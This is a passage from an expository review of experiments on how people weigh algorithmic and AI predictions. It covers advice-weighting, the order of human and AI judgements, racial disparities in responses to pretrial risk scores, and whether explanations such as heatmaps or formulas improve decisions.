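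How people weigh algorithmic against human advice also depends on how the human is described. Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people forecasting stock prices gave more weight to advice from a human expert than to the same kind of advice from a statistical method. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants instead. People may assume that an algorithm's advice is better than another participant's but worse than an expert's. That would fit the meta-analysis, in which an adviser's described quality best predicted how much weight the advice received.

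A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues supports this kind of explanation. People tended to prefer AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. If either condition was not met, they tended to prefer the human. This would explain why many people accept an algorithm's sales forecast but want a doctor to choose their treatment. The finding fits the dating experiment less well, unless participants saw predicting a stranger's taste as a matter of calculation.

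Finally, the before-and-after design lets people move partway towards a prediction, which a forced choice does not. Someone who moves 40% of the way to every prediction is using the algorithm, but might choose their own forecasts if forced to pick one source for all ten. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The before-and-after design always allows this, so it is likely to find more reliance than a forced choice.

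### The same weight in every case

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using nearly the same weights each time, whether or not they know something that the algorithm does not. The paper calls this naïve advice-weighting. An average weight of 0.4 could also come from a person who follows the prediction closely in some cases and ignores it in others, and that person might be relying on the algorithm very well.

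Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 200 units for each of two products. A manager knows nothing special about the first and would have guessed 160, so she should accept 200. For the second, she knows that a competitor has just recalled its version, which will add 60 sales, so she correctly guesses 260. If she averages her guess with the algorithm's prediction both times, giving the prediction a weight of 0.5, she forecasts 180 and 230. With the same weight, she has relied on the algorithm too little for the first product and too much for the second.

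Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed the bias and calculated that it raised prediction error by 20–61%. Encouraging people to trust algorithms more, or less, in general would not correct it, because more trust would improve the manager's first forecast but worsen her second.

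Their first remedy was feature transparency, which means telling people what information the algorithm uses, even if its workings stay hidden. In a second experiment, this cut prediction error by 25%. A manager who learns that the algorithm has no data on recalls knows when to depart from it. In a third experiment, they tried to stop people from averaging at all by telling them to use only their private information when deciding how far to deviate from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The manager then starts from 200 in both cases, adding nothing for the first product and 60 for the second.

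The remedy addresses the problem of shared evidence described by Amin and colleagues, because people are asked to separate what they alone know from what the algorithm has already counted. Unlike most explanations that researchers test, a list of the algorithm's inputs is the same for every product and gives no reason for any one prediction, but it shows people what information the algorithm lacks. The remedy should help most when people have a clear piece of outside information whose effect they can estimate. A judge's impression of a defendant is harder to convert into percentage points and to separate from facts already in the file.

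### Whether judging first changes the result

Schoeffer and colleagues warned that people who answer first may anchor on their own number. Showing the prediction first carries a similar risk, since people may start from the algorithm's number and adjust too little.

Experiments that vary whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the prediction give mixed results. In 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked lay people to predict whether offenders would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's prediction immediately, and others saw it only after making their own. They found no sign that people anchored on the algorithm's prediction. Green and Chen's pretrial and loan experiments also included an "Update" condition, in which participants gave their own estimate before they saw the prediction.

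Order did affect clinicians' judgements in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

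In 2024, Agudo and colleagues reported two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when it came first, so judging first can protect people from bad advice. But it may not improve decisions overall, because the radiologists who answered first also resisted good advice. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is wrong, and on whether people who have already committed to an answer can still tell when to change it.

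Effort is another reason to expect the order to matter. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Someone who has to answer before seeing the prediction can't reduce their effort for that reason. The before-and-after design may therefore miss one of the main harms of showing a prediction, that people stop examining the case.

A person may have good reason to believe a prediction that appears first, so following it is not in itself evidence of anchoring. Collins makes this objection in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* to an experiment that led workers to expect an AI to be 85% accurate. The AI was that accurate in the training cases, but the researchers then deliberately reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 test cases, which left it 58% accurate. The workers who followed the reversed predictions were acting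 on what the researchers had taught them. To separate anchoring from reasonable trust, an experiment has to give two groups the same accurate information about the AI and vary only when the prediction appears.

### Weights for AI assistants, and what the ratio hides

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured reliance on the kinds of AI that people now use at work. In an online game, 69 participants in a university course acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After a first forecast, they saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI" run by the city, a "personal AI" assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, so participants were responding to the labels rather than to live systems.

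The weights depend heavily on how one calculates them:

| Source | All rounds fitted together | Average of each person's ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI has the most influence by the first method and the least by the second. The first method finds the single weight that best fits every forecast, so rounds count more when the recommendation was far from the first answer. Suppose a person moves 1 unit towards a recommendation 10 units away, and then 70 units towards one 100 units away. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both moves is 0.69.

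Neither method gives a reliable ranking of the three sources. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order, so any difference between sources could come from the tasks. When participants saw both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for enterprise AI, 0.28 for personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast.

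Besides dropping cases with small gaps, researchers often limit the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. This limit can make people appear to rely on predictions they ignored. Someone might ignore a prediction 5 points above their first answer but, on reflection, move 5 points up or down at random. Their weights would be 1 and −1, which average to 0. If the researcher changes each −1 to 0, the average becomes 0.5. Such choices hardly mattered in Liu and Sinchaisri's data, where the average for personal AI stayed at 0.41 whether they kept every nonzero gap or only gaps of at least 10 units, with or without the limits. The effect could be much larger in a dataset with many close predictions.

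A second answer may also be better than the first because the person has thought again. In the first part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 between the two forecasts. No group made a second forecast without advice, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering. Designs with more stages, such as Cohen and colleagues', have the same problem. A control group that answers again without new information would show how much of the improvement comes from answering twice.

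Most before-and-after experiments also show everyone the advice, while people at work often have to look for it. Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code and ten seconds, participants saw the recommendation in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they saw it in 20%, and more than half of the attempts failed. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the recommendation.

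## Experiments with risk scores: accuracy, trust and racial bias

In most of the before-and-after experiments, participants estimated quantities such as sales or chart positions. A risk score is a prediction about a person, and a bad response to it can keep that person in jail or deny them a loan. Researchers can also test whether people give the same score equal weight for black and white defendants. Green and Chen tested this in a series of experiments that began in 2018, with online workers in place of judges and loan officers.

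### The pretrial and loan experiment

In the largest of their 2019 experiments, Green and Chen recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After Green and Chen excluded those who failed attention or comprehension checks, 1,156 participants who judged defendants and 732 who judged loan applicants remained. Each participant saw 40 people from a pool of 300. They estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that a defendant would miss their court date or be arrested before trial if released, or the chance that an applicant would default. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, which rose with the squared-error accuracy score described earlier.

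The pretrial model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court. The loan model used seven facts about the applicant and the loan. Participants saw the facts that the model used, and in the pretrial setting they also saw the defendant's race and gender, which were not inputs to the model.

Green and Chen set three tests. For accuracy, people should estimate risk better with the model than without it. For reliability, they should be able to judge their own and the model's performance, and should rely on the model more where it is more accurate. For fairness, they should respond to the model in the same way whatever the defendant's race or gender. They expressed accuracy as a gain:

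gain = (condition's score − Baseline score) / (model's score − Baseline score)

A gain of 0 means participants did no better than people without the model, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the model. "RA" in the table stands for risk assessment.

| Condition | What participants saw | Gain, pretrial | Gain, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0 | 0 |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the model's prediction | 0.464 | 0.682 |
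| Default | The same, with the prediction already filled in as the answer | No reliable difference from RA Prediction | No reliable difference |
| Update | The profile first, then the prediction and a chance to revise | 0.603 | 0.821 |
| Explanation | The prediction and the facts that raised or lowered it | No reliable difference from RA Prediction | No reliable difference |
| Feedback | The prediction, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.011 | 0.327 |

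### Accuracy

In the pretrial setting, people without the model (the Baseline condition) scored 0.750 on average, and the model scored 0.803. Seeing the plain prediction raised people's average to 0.774, closing a little under half of the gap. Every other condition except Feedback also beat Baseline, but none matched the model.

Update did best in both settings, although the evidence that it beat the plain prediction is modest. The p-values were 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans, and a strict correction for comparing four new designs with the plain prediction would require a value below 0.0125. But the result was the same in two different tasks, which supports it.

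Most of Update's improvement over Baseline was present before participants saw the prediction for the current case. Their first estimates for defendants scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.750 in Baseline, and their final estimates scored 0.782. Green and Chen conclude that earlier predictions had trained participants to make better estimates. But people in the plain-prediction condition saw just as many predictions, so Update participants may have improved because they compared each prediction with an estimate they had already made.

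*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) concluded that answering first made little difference in the re-arrest experiment described earlier. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes the experiment and questions this conclusion, because the score that a rational person could have reached differed between the two conditions.

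Among participants who saw the model's predictions, those in the Feedback condition did worst. On their first defendant, before any feedback, 42.9% gave the same answer as the model. Over the next 39 defendants, the share averaged 26.4%, as participants shifted towards answers of 0% and 100%. Green and Chen attribute the shift to the binary feedback. A participant who answers 30% learns only whether the defendant broke the terms of release, and may conclude that the right answer was 100% or 0%.

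This mistake reduces earnings. If the true risk is 30%, answering 30% every time earns 0.79 on average, while answering 0% earns 0.70, even though 0% matches the outcome in seven cases out of ten. The result therefore applies to feedback about single, uncertain outcomes. Pooled results from other experiments suggest that feedback can help.

Part of the model's benefit may have come from correcting people's estimates of the overall level of risk, rather than from helping them tell risky defendants from safe ones. In the pool of 300, 32.3% broke the terms of release, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.781 on average, better than people did with the plain prediction and almost as well as they did with Update. For loans, the same strategy would have scored about 0.806, compared with 0.802 for the plain prediction and 0.813 for Update. People without the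 model lost many of their points by misjudging the overall level of risk, an error a participant could correct after seeing a few predictions.

### Whether people knew when to rely on the model

At the end of the task, participants rated the model's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions. More accurate participants did not report more confidence in any condition. Participants also did not rate the model higher when it was more accurate, and in the Update condition they rated it lower.

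The second finding is less damning than it looks. The model was more accurate for some participants than for others because each saw a different set of 40 people, but most participants never learned the outcomes, so they had no direct way to notice this. However, ratings from the Feedback group, which did learn the outcomes, were no better.

To test calibrated reliance, Green and Chen compared the model's influence on each estimate with the model's accuracy score in that case. They measured influence as the weight of advice, using the Baseline group's average in place of the participant's first judgement. Participants relied on the model more where it scored better only in the Explanation condition of the loans setting. In the pretrial setting, participants in the RA Prediction, Feedback and Explanation conditions relied on it more where it scored worse. The other six combinations of condition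 and setting showed no link between influence and accuracy.

The explanation therefore helped people choose when to rely on the model in one task and was associated with worse choices in the other. Green and Chen do not establish why. With ten such tests, one positive result is weak evidence that this kind of explanation works for loans.

The test itself has a further problem. A perfectly calibrated model has an average accuracy score of 0.91 where it predicts 10% and 0.75 where it predicts 50%, because outcomes are harder to foresee when the risk is near one half. Yet both predictions are the best available, and a person with no other information should adopt both. Someone who copied every prediction would match the model's accuracy and still fail this test, because their reliance would never vary. A negative link between reliance and accuracy could appear simply because people gave more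 weight to predictions near 50%. The results show that participants did not pick out the cases in which the prediction would turn out to be close to the outcome, but they do not show that participants could have done so.

### Racial bias in responses to the prediction

Green and Chen could test for racial bias only in the pretrial setting, because the loan data did not record race. They looked first at defendants for whom the model's prediction was higher than the average Baseline estimate. When participants saw the plain prediction, its influence on their estimates averaged 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. With that much influence, a participant who would otherwise have estimated 20% but saw a prediction of 40% would estimate 30% for a black defendant and about 22% for a white one.

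Green and Chen call such differences disparate interactions. They arise when people use the prediction to make a decision, so an audit of the model alone cannot detect them. In all five conditions with a prediction, the model raised estimates more strongly for black defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Where the model's prediction was lower than the Baseline estimate, it lowered estimates more strongly for white defendants, but this difference was significant only in Update, at 0.05.

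Update shrank the first gap by 81.5%, from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of the reduction could come from a difference in measurement, because in Update alone, Green and Chen calculated influence from each participant's own first estimate instead of the Baseline average.

Their other measure avoids the problem because it needs no first estimate. It is how far participants' final answers were above or below the model's prediction. With the plain prediction, this deviation was 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.6 points in Update (73.9% smaller) and 4.1 points in Feedback. So Update does seem to have reduced the disparity, while binary feedback increased it and also made people less accurate.

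Green and Chen (2019) found the same pattern in an earlier, simpler experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 online workers to judge 25 defendants each, with or without a model's prediction. When the prediction was higher than the estimate of people who didn't see it, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups, at 0.61 for black defendants and 0.60 for white defendants.

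Predictions that pulled estimates upwards raised the average by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, which is a small difference. The difference in influence was 0.14, much smaller than the 0.38 in the later experiment, although both experiments used US court records, similar models and workers from the same website. Together, they therefore establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

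The earlier experiment also gives some evidence about the cause. When the prediction raised people's estimates of risk, it had more influence if the defendant was black, had more prior convictions, or was charged with a violent crime. Black defendants in the data had more prior convictions on average. The model had already taken those convictions into account, so people were partly counting them twice.

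Double-counting could also explain much of the deviation from the model. Participants went above the prediction for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and below it for 29.2% of black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Once Green and Chen controlled for criminal record, age and type of offence, race had no significant effect on these deviations. A participant could ignore race and still produce this gap by giving too much weight to a long record. Telling people which facts the model has already counted might reduce double-counting, but would not address a direct response to race.

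The Explanation condition in the later experiment was partly meant to provide this remedy, but participants still deviated upwards for black defendants compared with white ones.

### Counterfactual and feature explanations

Explanations might have failed in that experiment because Green and Chen tested only one kind. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested four kinds with 559 online workers, each of whom judged 30 defendants. They trained their own model on data from ProPublica, a news organisation that had investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts.

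Two groups saw counterfactual explanations, each giving three examples of changes to the defendant's profile that would have switched the model's prediction between high and low risk. Any of the model's six facts could change in the "diverse" version, but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change in the "selective" version. Two other groups saw feature explanations, which showed either a full ranking of the facts that raised and lowered the prediction or only the most influential fact in each direction.

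| What participants saw with the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.56 |
| Full feature explanation | 0.54 |
| Selective feature explanation | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.38 |

All five groups with the model were more accurate than people without it, but no explanation improved accuracy beyond showing the prediction alone. Participants on average rated most of the explanations as moderately useful or better, but those who found them more useful were no more accurate, so these ratings would have misled a designer about whether the explanations helped.

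When the model had wrongly classed a defendant as high or low risk, people who saw diverse counterfactuals did better than people who saw only the prediction. But their overall gain was lower, possibly because the counterfactuals made them depart from the model more often even when it was right.

On calibration, Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite of Green and Chen. In every condition, the model had more influence on participants for whom it was more accurate. But Green and Chen compared single estimates, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared participants, each with a different set of 30 defendants, and left out the 17% whose influence fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Some sets may have contained more clear-cut defendants, on whom the model did well and people readily agreed with it, so the result does not show that a participant could tell a good prediction from a bad one.

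Their results on race differ more sharply. They found no significant racial gap in influence, and participants lowered the model's predictions more for black defendants than for white ones in every condition. The difference in these reductions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.15 with the prediction alone and 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. One participant tended to lower the algorithm's scores for black defendants, writing that it would have absorbed some racism from its programmers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that public debate about biased algorithms had made people more alert to the problem.

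If so, disparate interactions depend on what people believe about the algorithm, and those beliefs can change within a few years. To correct for a bias, people also need to know how large it is. Only the group given the full feature explanation could tell how fair the model had been in the cases they saw, and no group relied on the model more when it was fairer.

The wider evidence is also unsettled. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but few high-quality studies.

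### Telling people about the model's bias

A more direct approach is to tell people how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone to 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart.

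Chance can explain this fall. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both races would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points by luck with four candidates of each race, 19 points with eight and 14 points with 16. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the gaps they found are no larger than an unbiased participant would produce. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the charts reduced bias. A fair test would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

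### From estimates to decisions

A more accurate estimate of risk may not lead to a better decision, because a judge also has to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against his liberty and the harm that jail would do to him. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a prediction changes how people weigh risk against other concerns, as well as how they estimate it.

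Green and Chen assigned 2,140 online workers to a pretrial task or a task about government home-improvement loans meant to help low-income applicants. In each task, only some workers saw the model's prediction. Some workers estimated risk, while others decided whether to detain a defendant or reject an application. Green and Chen didn't ask the decision-makers for estimates because doing so would have drawn their attention to risk. Instead, they used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a proxy for the risk the decision-makers perceived.

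| | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial: average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Pretrial: defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: average estimated risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

People who saw the prediction thought that loan applicants were much safer, yet they rejected slightly more of them, although the difference in rejections was not statistically significant. When people perceived a 30% risk, the fitted probability of rejection was 8.7% without the prediction and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen conclude that the prediction made people more averse to risk at every level of perceived risk.

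In the pretrial task, the prediction made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. It lowered the probability of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%.

Green and Chen then simulated decisions in which the prediction changed only participants' risk estimates, not how they weighed risk. Compared with that simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk raised the loan rejection rate from 14.9% to 23.2%. It lowered pretrial detention for both races, but more for white defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw the prediction expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it.

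This conclusion depends on using stated estimates as a substitute for perceived risk. People who have to state a percentage may write 38% for an applicant they regard as fairly safe, then lower it to 24% after seeing the model's prediction. A decision-maker who also regards the applicant as fairly safe never has to state a number, so the prediction may not change that view. The estimates would then fall while the rejections stayed the same, without anyone becoming more averse to risk. Asking decision-makers for an estimate after their last decision, when it could no longer affect what they did, would help test this explanation. Green and Chen ruled out a different one, that the prediction merely made people more confident in their estimates.

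### Lay participants, weak models and missing outcomes

None of the participants in these experiments was acting as a judge or loan officer. Green and Chen argue that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people, and that experiments with lay people can reveal problems before a court adopts a tool. But results with professionals could differ in either direction. Experts tend to take less advice, and judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, so the average influence of 0.61 in the first experiment may be too high for a courtroom. A judge also sees the defendant's face and name, which could make racial bias stronger than a word in a written profile does. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe such experiments as a way to diagnose what might go wrong and accept that they cannot replace tests in real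 settings.

The models were also weak. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial model in the six-condition experiment assigned the first a higher risk about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Risk scores in US courts perform about as well, so this is realistic. But the model's accuracy score was only 0.022 higher than the score for answering 30% every time, which makes it hard to detect whether participants could use its predictions to tell defendants apart.

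Participants had little chance of predicting better than the model, because they had almost no information beyond what it used. A judge may have more, such as a statement from the defendant's employer or news that he has just entered treatment. To protect defendants' privacy, Green and Chen also showed only people whose listed attributes matched those of at least two others in the data. This removed the most unusual defendants, for whom a person's judgement might add the most. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people use predictions poorly when they have no extra information, but they provide little evidence about people who have it.

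Green and Chen knew the outcomes only for defendants whom a judge had released and for applicants who had received a loan. The detained defendants may have been riskier in ways that their records do not show, so the accuracy results may not hold for everyone who comes before a court. The recorded outcomes may also be racially biased, because an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol.

These gaps matter less for comparisons between conditions, because all the groups in an experiment judged people from the same pool. They matter least for the racial differences in influence and deviation, which Green and Chen calculated from participants' estimates and the model's predictions without using outcomes.

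## Experiments with and without explanations of a model's prediction

Explanations did not make people more accurate in the risk-score experiments of Green and Chen or of Ibrahim and colleagues. But nobody can predict very well whether a defendant will be arrested, so explanations might still help on easier problems. Researchers have tested explanations in tasks involving fake reviews, flat prices, logic questions, mazes and plates of food. In most of this work, they explain conventional models by highlighting influential words or features or, if the model is simple enough, by showing its whole formula.

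### What the comparison isolates

If researchers show everyone the prediction and choose at random who also sees an explanation, they can attribute a reliable difference in accuracy to the explanation. But an explanation can change people's answers without changing their average accuracy. For example, if it leads each person to accept one more right prediction and one more wrong one, the gain and the loss cancel out. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

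A gain in accuracy can also mislead. If a person follows a share f of a model's yes/no predictions without regard to whether they are right, and the model is right with probability p, then

accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

Following 10 percentage points more of a model's predictions raises people's accuracy by 7.4 points if the model is right 87% of the time, but not at all if it is right half the time. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often will therefore look useful in any experiment with an accurate model.

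The result also depends on what the comparison group sees. An explanation may help people more than a prediction alone, but no more than a prediction with a confidence level, which is much easier to produce. A difference between the groups also doesn't show whether people used the content of the explanation or were merely reassured by having one. To tell which, researchers need a third group that sees a meaningless explanation.

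### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, included such a group. Each condition had 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other online workers had written the deceptive ones. The model gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Its heatmap shaded the ten most heavily weighted words, using darker shades for larger weights, but did not show whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "deceptive".

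| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one of each kind | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

Without help, people did no better than guessing. Showing them a heatmap without the prediction improved their accuracy only slightly, but adding a heatmap to the prediction raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

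Nearly all of that improvement came from following the model more often. Participants who saw the heatmap agreed with the prediction in 78.7% of cases and were right in 72.5%. By the formula above, someone who blindly followed the same share of predictions would be right 71.2% of the time. The participants' agreement and accuracy rates imply that they accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones.

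Participants who saw the prediction with words highlighted at random agreed with the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The real heatmap raised agreement further, and Lai and Tan think this is because people got useful information from the weights. It could also mean that sensible highlighting is more convincing than random highlighting, whether or not the prediction is right.

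Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan told people that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, they still followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

In 2024, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed the experiment and found that it had been almost impossible for people and the model together to do better than either alone. Always following the model would have beaten nearly every group, and even a rational person who decided case by case whether to follow it would have done only marginally better than that. The experiment can therefore show that heatmaps increase compliance, but it is a poor test of whether they help people and models correct each other's mistakes.

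The reanalysis also compared the heatmap with the accuracy statement. Both groups lost about the same amount from following the model too rarely, but the group that read the accuracy statement lost less from following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and their co-authors suggest that the statement gave people information about how the predictions relate to the truth. That can't be the whole reason, because the same 87% accuracy figure appeared with every review, so people couldn't use it to tell which predictions were wrong.

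### A model about as accurate as its users

By 2020, many papers had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in the experiments they reviewed, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that the two together could be more accurate than either alone.

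The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Some workers judged whether each of 50 reviews, either of beers or of books on Amazon, was mostly positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of each set. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the model was right 65% of the time. Workers who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by just copying the model.

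Every group that had the model's help saw its prediction and confidence, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first kind supported only the predicted answer, and the second also supported the runner-up. The third, which Bansal and colleagues called adaptive, included support for the runner-up only when the model's confidence was low. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by a program that estimates each word's influence or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, they were short written arguments, which a researcher condensed from a preparation book or wrote for answers the book did not explain.

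On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when Bansal and colleagues added an explanation of the predicted answer. On all three tasks, every group that saw the model's predictions was more accurate than either people or the model alone, but no kind of explanation was significantly better than showing the prediction and confidence without one.

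The average difference was small, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer did about 5% better on the model's mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the model make obvious errors taught participants to rely on it less.

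The evidence on wrong predictions is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone who did a task saw the same cases. The model was wrong on only 8 beer reviews, 8 book reviews and 7 LSAT questions. The LSAT task was also particularly hard for participants, because a person had written a polished argument for each wrong answer. Automatically generated explanations of wrong answers might be less polished, and their flaws easier to notice.

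Bansal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to people relying too much on the model when they saw explanations. A 2024 reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues, which covers only the LSAT task, partly supports this. Participants did follow the model more often than a rational person would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more, and explanations did not significantly reduce either effect. Telling these participants to trust the model less would therefore have improved their performance little, because they needed help recognizing which answers were wrong.

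Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because participants saw each question only once and could not know how often the model was right on it. But the conclusion was the same when using the lower estimate of the rational benchmark.

### Showing how the model works

Heatmaps and highlights give only a rough idea of how a model reaches its prediction. Many people have argued for models simple enough to show in full, so that users can see when a model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments on New York flat prices with 3,800 people.

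Participants saw eight facts about each flat and a model's predicted price. Only some participants saw the model's formula. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose flats for which both models predicted almost the same price, then rounded the predictions so that everyone saw the same one for each ordinary flat.

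In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each flat, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

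The researchers made up the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which almost certainly makes the predicted price too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted this, yet they went below the prediction less often, and by less on average, than people who did not see it (p = 0.003 for the difference in average deviation). The invented flat has no true price to measure errors against, but the experiment also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who saw a formula made larger errors on that flat. Both results held in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the United States.

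The third experiment used the before-and-after design. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of all twelve flats before they heard about any model. When they later saw the predictions, those who saw a formula this time corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not. Their weight of advice was also about the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they told half the participants when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who were not told, those who saw the formula did worse on the unusual flats, as before, but among those who were told, there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

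This supports the distraction account without proving it. The message asked people to consider the unusual layout when making predictions, so it may have worked as a general warning about the model. Showing the formula may also still have done some harm for the stranger of the two unusual flats (p = 0.10). Still, it is easy to follow the practical advice to have people look at the case first, to flag unusual cases, and to hide the formula until someone asks for it.

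In a pilot for the third experiment, participants made a first estimate, saw the model and revised their estimate for one flat at a time. Those who saw the two-fact formula soon began to make first estimates close to the model's prediction, apparently because they had learned the formula. They then revised their estimates only slightly, so the revisions understated the model's large influence on them. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting every first estimate before introducing the model.

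### When checking costs less than solving

The experiments so far suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow a model's prediction, or distract them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check whether the answer is right, and that most of these explanations don't. It considers this much more important than whether the explanation accurately describes how the model works.

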